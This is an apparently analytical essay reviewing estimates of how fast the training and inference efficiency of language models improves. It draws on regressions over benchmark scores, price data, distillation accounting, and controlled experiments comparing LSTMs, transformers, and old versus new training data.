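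As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including a tenth added for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them on each token, so its training took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In its reasoning mode, it outscored the older model. Training compute therefore fell elevenfold between the two models, a rate of about 47× a year, which is close to the weighted mean. The two base models, before post-training, were also about level on a different set of tests, so reasoning training cannot account for the whole gain. But Scher picked the pair partly because both were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out, so the comparison illustrates the trend more than it tests it.

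Taking other studies into account, Scher estimates catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. That interval still includes the older estimate of about 3× a year, which was based on past pre-training.

### How a handful of models can set the rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried the same approach as a check on their regressions. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide on their scale, and fitted a line in each band with at least three record holders. The estimates from the ten bands ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300× and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×, although they share two-thirds of their range.

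Part of the problem is that the bands are wide. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a slope of 0.168 within the Llama families, which implies that a model at the top of a band should need about six times the compute of one at the bottom, even if both used identical methods. A line that starts near the top of a band and ends near the bottom will therefore show a fall in compute that doesn't come from greater efficiency. Narrower bands would reduce this error but leave even fewer models in each.

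They also measured how much capability rose among models with about the same training compute. The median was 0.4 units a year, which at the same slope is equivalent to about an 11× annual increase in training compute. The two medians agree well, but they rely on the same models and compute estimates, so their agreement is little evidence against errors in the data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues consider the direct comparison less reliable than their main method and put it in an appendix. Scher disagrees. The main estimate depends on the effect of compute within three Llama families, twelve models in all, and he sees no reason to trust those twelve more than the larger number of models used in the direct comparison. Both objections are fair. The direct comparison doesn't assume that all models share one slope, but it uses only the few models that set records, so one unusual model can change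 the result.

Short intervals make this worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, and GPT-5 took around five times less training compute. That difference is between two companies, one of which used compute less efficiently, and it is almost no evidence of how methods changed in July 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that carelessly treating it as one month's progress would give a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million. Over five years, the same fivefold difference would multiply the yearly rate by only about 1.4.

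A comparison over such a long interval gives a much lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same training compute as GPT-3 (2020) and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have brought the same improvement, and its estimate implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. This is one pair of models from one company, and the rate may have been higher towards the end of the period.

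Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached a corrected score of 15 percent on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the compute needed fell about 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, but they mention that figure only as an unreported result and do not name the model behind it. The first model passed 15 percent in January 2023, and the data end in March 2025. Over those 26 months, the compute needed fell about 6× a year among major developers and 63× a year with small developers included. Both rates would be higher if the last record came before March 2025.

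The 50-fold fall also partly reflects differences between companies. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, progress shared by the whole field accounts for a factor of about 7.5, and the difference between Google's and Nvidia's average efficiency accounts for a factor of about 10. (The product is more than 50 because Minitron also scored slightly higher.) Both factors count when estimating how little compute anyone now needs to train a model of that standard. But a forecast should not include both, because a developer can switch from average to excellent methods only once.

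### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Another difficulty is that the 10²¹·⁴ FLOP recorded for Minitron 4B leaves out the compute used for the larger model it came from. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters, then used the original to train the smaller one. DistilBERT's thirtyfold gain also left out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI thinks the same problem applies to synthetic data, since a large model often writes the text that a small one learns from.

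How much this matters depends on how much of the teacher's training compute one counts toward the student. Suppose a teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student with nearly the same score takes 3 × 10²³. Counting only the student's compute, as is usual, gives a 33-fold saving. If the developer trained the teacher only to produce this student, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and there is no saving. If a hundred students share the teacher, each student's share of the teacher's compute is 10²³ FLOP, and the saving is 25-fold.

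Scher argues that a measure of catch-up progress should leave out the teacher model's compute. Once a strong model exists, other developers can use it to make training data or even to help with research, so latecomers need less compute. He concedes that the argument fails if the strong model's owner can keep other developers from learning from it. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main analysis because they want to know what a given amount of compute can achieve in a final training run, especially at the frontier. Distilled models therefore belong in a measure of catch-up progress but not in one of frontier progress.

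### Longer reasoning, familiar tests

Scher's data also include reasoning models, which he scores at their highest reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets about 50 points on the index when it reasons at length and 41 when it does not. His accounting gives both versions the same training compute and leaves out the extra inference compute. Scher does not think this matters much because he is concerned with dangerous capabilities, and the inference cost of a single harmful task is usually small compared with a serious attacker's budget. The omission is harder to defend for ordinary commercial work, where the same task may run millions of times.

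His figures also leave out most post-training compute. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of these models, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. The omission will matter more as reasoning training grows.

Newer models may also score well because developers train them for popular benchmarks and because benchmark questions leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. The index that Scher used puts weight on recent tasks such as operating software tools, which nobody was training models for in early 2023. It therefore understates how good a model from that year was at the work its developers intended. Epoch AI regards benchmark-targeted training as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, since some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

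*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how large the distortion could be in estimates of falling prices. Zhu built a capability scale from benchmark scores and anchored it with ten older benchmarks. Nine of these could be tested for signs of contamination, and six behaved differently for newer models in a way consistent with it. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it narrowed the gaps between them. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it also reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.40 to 0.51 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. The third method gave a smaller reduction that could have been zero. Estimates of training efficiency depend on the same gaps, so a benchmark that ranks models correctly may still give the wrong rate of efficiency gains.

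The Epoch AI essay takes these problems into account and gives a guess of around 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. It calls the evidence shoddy and does not claim to derive the number.

### Whether the quoted rates measure the same thing

Different studies can arrive at similar rates without supporting one another. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the match between three figures often quoted together is a coincidence. The figures are a halving time of about eight months from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× a year from prices. The first two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

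Byrnes separates progress into five kinds: better learning algorithms, methods for handling long contexts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he thinks do not fit the idea of efficiency. He roughly estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and the correction of its training recipe. He attributes much of the published eight-month figure to gains that grow with scale. He says he has no experience training language models, and these estimates are guesses based on other people's results.

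Gains from tuning for hardware are easy to count twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, traffic between them lowers this to 40 percent, and its engineers restore it to 60. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who multiplies that by the growth in the number of chips counts the same improvement twice. Such work saves time and money but does not change the number of operations, so it should not appear in a comparison of training FLOP. One reply to Byrnes lists published utilisation figures for large training runs, which went from 30 percent in 2019 to between 38 and 55 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. These figures show no sustained exponential gain. Byrnes rewrote this part of his argument in response.

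Byrnes also applied his categories to nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project, which matches GPT-2's results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them. Removing the hardware factor leaves 100×, or about 1.9× a year, well below Scher's rate. GPT-2's performance is far easier to match than that of any model near today's frontier, and both Scher's critics and the price data below suggest that the rate depends on the level of performance being matched.

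One reader objected that reinforcement learning does belong in the measure, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. That fits the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, provided the total includes the compute for the extra training. Another reader pointed to Gopher, which matched the score of two open model families from 2023 on a commonsense test with about a tenth of the compute, although it was two years older. The reader credited better methods at DeepMind, and Byrnes replied that DeepMind also had about twenty times as much text from books. Neither explanation has been tested, but the case shows that newer models are not always more efficient.

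Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason why running a model of given quality keeps getting cheaper. A reader objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, because once every company distils its small models, the small ones improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes agreed about the ratio between them, but argued that the size needed for a fixed score can keep falling even if distillation itself doesn't improve. Suppose one developer distils an older frontier model into 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer and better one into 40 billion. The 40-billion-parameter model may match the larger one because it was distilled from a better model. This continues only while frontier models keep improving, so this part of catch-up progress depends on frontier progress and is not a separate source of progress.

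### What prices add

Prices offer indirect evidence of efficiency gains without requiring estimates of training compute. A smaller model costs less to run, so prices should fall if developers can reach the same score with fewer parameters. If they kept to about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a third of the parameters would cost a third as much per token to run and, because it would train on a third as many tokens, take a ninth of the compute to train.

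However, developers often train small models past that ratio or distil them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. The price of using a model can therefore fall while the cost of training it rises.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run an entire benchmark. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model had used. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They then fitted

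log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

so that β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The main estimates use only models on the price frontier, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and better.

Gundlach and colleagues made two corrections to estimate algorithmic progress from falling prices. To limit the effect of falling profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices near cost. They then divided the annual price-reduction factor by 1.43 to account for hardware, because the same hardware performance gets about 30 percent cheaper each year.

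| Benchmark and models | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | After the hardware correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, price frontier | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond, open-weight frontier | 4.6× | 2.2× to 9.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME, price frontier | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 8.2× |
| Mock AIME, open-weight frontier | 4.7× | 1.9× to 11.3× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified, price frontier | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 3.3× |
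| GPQA Diamond, all open-weight models | 1.2× | 0.6× to 2.4× | 0.85× |

Their main estimates are that cost fell 5× to 10× a year, and that algorithms, which here include better data and distillation, contributed about 3× a year. These results depend heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those off the price frontier, the last row shows that the cost of a given GPQA score barely fell, and it did not fall at all after the hardware correction. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for goals other than low cost, such as speed. Selecting only the cheapest models may also make progress look faster, as similar selection does with training compute.

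Here too, costs fell faster for harder targets. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest band.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the 3.2× figure as agreeing with estimates from pre-training and gives it half the weight in a combined estimate of efficiency progress. Byrnes warns against this inference. Distillation and longer training can lower running costs without lowering total training compute, so a 3× yearly reduction in running costs is weak evidence for a 3× yearly reduction in training compute. The price data do make it less likely that all software progress runs at 60×, and Scher himself regards them as a small reason to lower his estimate.

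### Price per token and price per task

Other studies find much faster declines because they track the price per token. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price per token for reaching a fixed score fell between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Scher's threshold method, applied to token prices, gives a weighted mean of 82× and a median of 37×. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures: they count the tokens each model uses, they leave out the early period of 2022 and 2023 when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Cottier and colleagues.

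The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that reasoning models can write orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same benchmark. If a small model now reaches a given score at a tenth of the previous price per token, but only by writing ten times as many tokens, the customer pays the same as before.

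Scher's two Qwen models show why even the price per task is an uncertain guide to algorithmic efficiency. The older model generated about 8.5 million tokens to complete the index, which would cost roughly $3.40 at typical prices. The newer one generated about 60 million, which would cost about $38, or eleven times as much, although it took only an eleventh of the compute to train. Yet the newer model uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token, against 72 billion for the older one, so by the usual rule of two operations per parameter it needed only about a third as much inference compute for the whole test. The price per token was what hosting companies chose to charge, and it hardly reflected the difference in computation.

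Zhu finds a far slower decline than either group. In an ordinary price index, which follows the same models from month to month, token prices fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. But suppliers rarely cut the price of an existing model; they release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated how price varies with capability across the whole market and tracked how that relationship changed. The quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7×, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1× to 2.4×. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

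This does not directly contradict the faster estimates, because Zhu averages over all models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model at each score. Buyers of expensive models may not pay much less when the cheapest models fall in price. But the cheapest models in Zhu's data also fell in price more slowly than earlier studies suggest, so the period studied may also explain some of the difference. Hardware getting 1.4× cheaper a year could alone explain much of a 1.7× price decline.

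Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. The evidence is thin because the token counts cover few of the cheapest models and come from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, whose 2026 study also allows for different reasoning settings, estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13× a year since 2023. Zhu's data cannot be used to test that estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

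At the frontier, longer reasoning and larger models have more than offset the fall in token prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. Among models on the price frontier, GPQA scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software, where they suspect reinforcement learning improved the models without directly raising the cost of each use.

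## Controlled training experiments on architectures and data

In a controlled experiment, researchers train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. They know how much compute each run used, and they avoid the problem Whitfill describes, in which better laboratories choose larger or smaller runs. But few researchers outside the big companies can afford large training runs, so most of the others have to extrapolate from very small models.

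Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this approach to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023. Their experiments on small models accounted for less than a hundredth of that gain. They argue that most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer and the later correction of its training recipe, two changes whose benefit grows with compute.

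### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older version. They tried several learning rates for each variant and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. That is a poor loss, equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

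| What the component does | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales the numbers passing through the network | After each block (post-RMSNorm) | Before each block (pre-RMSNorm) | 1.87× |
| Adjusts the parameters during training | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| Applies a non-linear function within each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
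| Sets how fast the learning rate changes | Several older schedules | Cosine decay | under 1.05× |

Researchers usually assume that the efficiency gains from separate improvements multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. These measured gains come from lines fitted to many runs, while individual training curves give 2.7× for the first comparison and 5.9× for the second. The shortfall is therefore real in both comparisons, but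 its size is uncertain.

Their explanation is that the parts of a modern network work well together. An old component may hurt performance more in a modern network than it did in its original one, so removing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed.

They then included estimates from other research for three changes they could not test at this size: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76×, which is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

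### A gain that grows without new inventions

The 22,000-fold estimate was for much larger models, so the two results could both be right if some improvements matter more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and both kinds of transformer at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute C:

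- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Retro transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089
- Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. Changing the optimiser made little difference to the rate of improvement.

A difference in slope makes the efficiency gain depend on scale. Suppose the old method's loss, above the irreducible part, is aC^−α and the new method's is bC^−β, with β larger than α. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β). Dividing C by this amount gives

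gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The exponent on C is positive because β exceeds α, so the gain grows with compute even without new inventions. If α and β were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

In this formula, C is the compute of the old method. One can instead start from a transformer trained with compute C and ask how much more an LSTM would need to match it:

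gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

By the published fits, an LSTM would need about 6 times as much compute to match the retro transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 30 times at 10¹⁷, 130 times at 10¹⁹ and 1,300 times at 10²². The ratio depends on which model's budget is fixed. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the 2023 budget in the paper, but a transformer could match an LSTM trained with that budget using only about 230 times less. Gundlach and colleagues fix the transformer's budget.

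Their estimate for 2023 has three parts:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the original training recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Correction of the recipe (Chinchilla) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total works out to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.83×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.5× gap could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements they did not test, or errors in the slopes. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 7×, but warned that this might be too low if the design also helped developers use more compute productively.

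The gain from correcting the recipe also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not train models by the old recipe but used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate how such models would have performed. Their formula gives almost no gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks this may be why the mistake lasted until 2022, because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs. The calculation uses the scaling law's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later showed to be wrong. With the corrected constants, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be about 2.4×. More of the total gain would then be attributed to the transformer, but the total would hardly change, because the transformers in the experiments already followed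 something close to the better recipe.

### Progress relative to what

The measured pace of progress therefore depends on the baseline. If a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.1 times the previous year's compute and never changes the design, its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by a factor of 4.1^(β/α − 1) a year. Gundlach and colleagues put this growth at 63 percent, and the rounded slopes above give 59 or 73 percent, depending on which transformer one uses. Compared with ordinary dense transformers, the same models have a constant advantage of about 2×, so their efficiency does not grow.

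A one-time invention can look like a steady rate of progress. The transformer was introduced in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers used more compute for training. In a statistical fit that assumes the same gain at every scale, this growing advantage would appear as new algorithmic progress each year. If compute stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop too, even if researchers remained as productive.

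Commentary on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* often uses higher figures from an earlier version, whose abstract gave 6,930× for the period to 2023. The essay by Epoch AI and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) give figures above 20,000×, which extend to the largest training runs of 2025. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a summary from the lab that did the study, puts those runs at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and attributes 91 percent of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes. Extending the current version's trend to the same compute would give roughly 9,000×, so the later end date explains only part of the difference between the current version's figure and those above 20,000×.

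Forethought spreads the earlier gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of about seven months, close to Ho and colleagues' eight months. The Epoch AI essay gives the same gain as 2.23× a year, or a doubling time of about ten months, which implies a period of more than twelve years. The agreement with Ho and colleagues therefore depends on the start date.

Forethought also calculated from the earlier version that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. Developers with small budgets have gained even less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms became only about 20 times more efficient over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

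Forethought argues that if much of the yearly fall in compute requirements came from ever-larger training runs, progress under a treaty capping the size of runs would be slower and the cap would last longer than expected.

### Testing the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM line to models trained with no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI objects in its essay that they extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude, and that the scale dependence might itself change over that range. The LSTM line has to hold over an even wider range, because by these fits an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment, and nobody is likely to train one that large to check the extrapolation.

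The lines account for at least 98 percent of the variation within the measured range, but a small error in their slopes becomes a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the slopes by 25 percent while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they changed the slope without keeping that loss fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though some of those lines would no longer match the measurements. Other reasonable values for the irreducible loss made much less difference.

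The larger doubt is whether the LSTM had a fair chance. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and the Chinchilla correction shows that even experts can miss a better recipe for a long time. Gundlach and colleagues made a serious effort to treat the two equally:

- They tested eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for every design and used the results to choose the rate for the full runs.
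- They tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than one layer at every size and had a shallower slope.
- They compared an LSTM with and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The older literature recommended it, but the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without.

These checks cover only small models, and a single layer may be best for an LSTM with 20 million parameters but a poor choice for one with billions. The LSTMs also trained on 32-token sequences, following a 2017 recipe, while the transformers trained on 128-token sequences, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could reduce the gap or change the slope. They cite the SGD optimiser, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

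The total could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs provide a constant gain of at most 2×, citing comparisons at equal compute. Forethought points to two other studies in which the gain grows with scale, with estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total to nearly 12,000× and close about two-thirds of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale.

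The experiments make it likely that transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, and that this difference explains part of the historical efficiency trend. They are much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the total gain.

### Which improvements need large models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for the same effect in a wider range of methods. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until the model is large. They estimate from published results that the biggest gains are compute-dependent, at 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts.

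These estimates are rough. The transformer's range comes from translation experiments in the original 2017 paper, and the upper end compares a single transformer with an ensemble of older models. The 11× for mixture of experts is the ratio of the processor hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which also differed in their chips, data and other methods.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how many steps each modified model needed to reach the loss that an unmodified one had after 50,000 steps. FlashAttention, in the table below, does the same calculation as standard attention but organises it to suit a graphics processor's memory. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some calculations, and sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones.

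| Change | Classified as | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

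The results do not fit the two categories well. The combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The supposedly dependent changes did better in the larger model but still did not help. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the training was short compared with a full run of the larger model, which takes about 600,000 steps.

The last two figures in the table also conflict with the losses that Sanderson and colleagues report. Among the larger models, the unmodified one reached a loss of 3.542, multi-query attention 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418. A model that finishes with a lower loss must have matched the unmodified model's final loss at some point during training, so both gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, the case for compute-dependence is stronger than the table suggests.

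In these experiments, the separate gains did nearly multiply. The product of the gains from the three independent changes is 3.65× for the smaller model, and the measured gain was 3.48×. Sanderson and colleagues added modern parts to an old design, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one. The difference fits the idea that removal exaggerates the value of each part, although three components are a weak test.

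Counting operations can miss gains in speed. FlashAttention saved almost no steps, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention does not directly reduce training compute, but in its original tests it made a model about 12 times faster at producing text.

If many important improvements depend on scale, they may also be hard to discover, because a method that will help a large model can look useless in a small test. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training for GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas also look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concludes that large experiments are a significant advantage, so a fixed supply of compute would also limit automated researchers. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from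 smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are now close in size to the largest. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top-end processors, which is enough to show some effects of scale.

Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that restrictions on hardware would not stop progress, because some improvements work at every scale. This is compatible with Forethought's argument about caps, since developers could keep improving models under a cap, but more slowly than the long-run trend suggests.

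### The case for data

None of the experiments so far changed the training data, but the essay from Epoch AI explains why data probably matters. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to account for a gain that large.

Epoch AI takes up an earlier argument that most of the difference comes from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Alibaba trained it on large amounts of synthetic text that resembles the benchmarks, including mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Developers also pay experts to write problems and worked answers. Surge AI, one supplier of this material, had revenue of more than $1 billion. On this view,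 Qwen3 is better prepared for the benchmarks, though Llama 2 may still know more about subjects they don't cover, such as old internet forums.

This argument relies mostly on experience in the field, and the comparison between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but isn't sure it fits the measurements, since some studies find very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

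A model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so losses on two datasets are not comparable and experiments on data need a different measure of success. Gundlach and colleagues took their 3× figure for data from a study that compared datasets by how well the trained models did on a set of tests. That study claimed a 10× gain for its own new dataset, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues add that newer datasets may have a larger effect, and they cite an experiment published in September 2026.

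### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

For that experiment, the researchers chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. They could then train an old recipe on new data, or the reverse, and see whether the recipe or the data made more difference.

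They used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination. Every model used the same tokeniser and context length. They scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× per year. Six years of improvements in recipes gave 3.7×, or 1.24× per year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

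When architectures and data changed together, the gain was 1.57× a year (range 1.49× to 1.65×). That compounds to about 15× over six years, compared with 44× if the separate gains had multiplied. The combined gain was only slightly larger than the gain from data alone.

The researchers describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations of recipe and data in a grid, and adding one effect for each explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But even if the effects on scores add, the savings in compute need not multiply. For them to multiply, the same proportional increase in compute would have to raise scores by the same amount at every level, but very small models often do little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests. The grid also used a smaller compute budget than the headline figures and only one run per combination.

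Progress was uneven from year to year. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset of 22 varied sources including patents and scientific papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. One newer recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget. The gains also depend on which recipe and dataset represent each year. The researchers believe the true uncertainty for recipes is larger than their error bars, because they could do only limited tuning of the learning rates.

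A rate of 1.57× a year is about half of the 3× from Ho and colleagues, and over six years it compounds to 15× rather than 729×. The gap is partly due to sources of progress that the experiment leaves out. All the recipes are transformers, so it misses the switch from LSTMs. Each recipe also used the best balance of parameters and tokens, so the Chinchilla correction does not count as progress. The experiment also excludes better tokenisers, mixture-of-experts designs and synthetic data. It therefore comes closer to measuring the small, steady improvements since 2019, and its results match Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements to the model itself were modest in small runs.

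### Whether the result would hold in large models

The researchers give several reasons why data might matter less, and model design more, in a large model. A small model can store little, so it performs worse when much of its training text is low quality. A large model can store more and may benefit from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Repetition helps less than new text, and companies now train some models on up to a hundred times more data than the most compute-efficient ratio requires.

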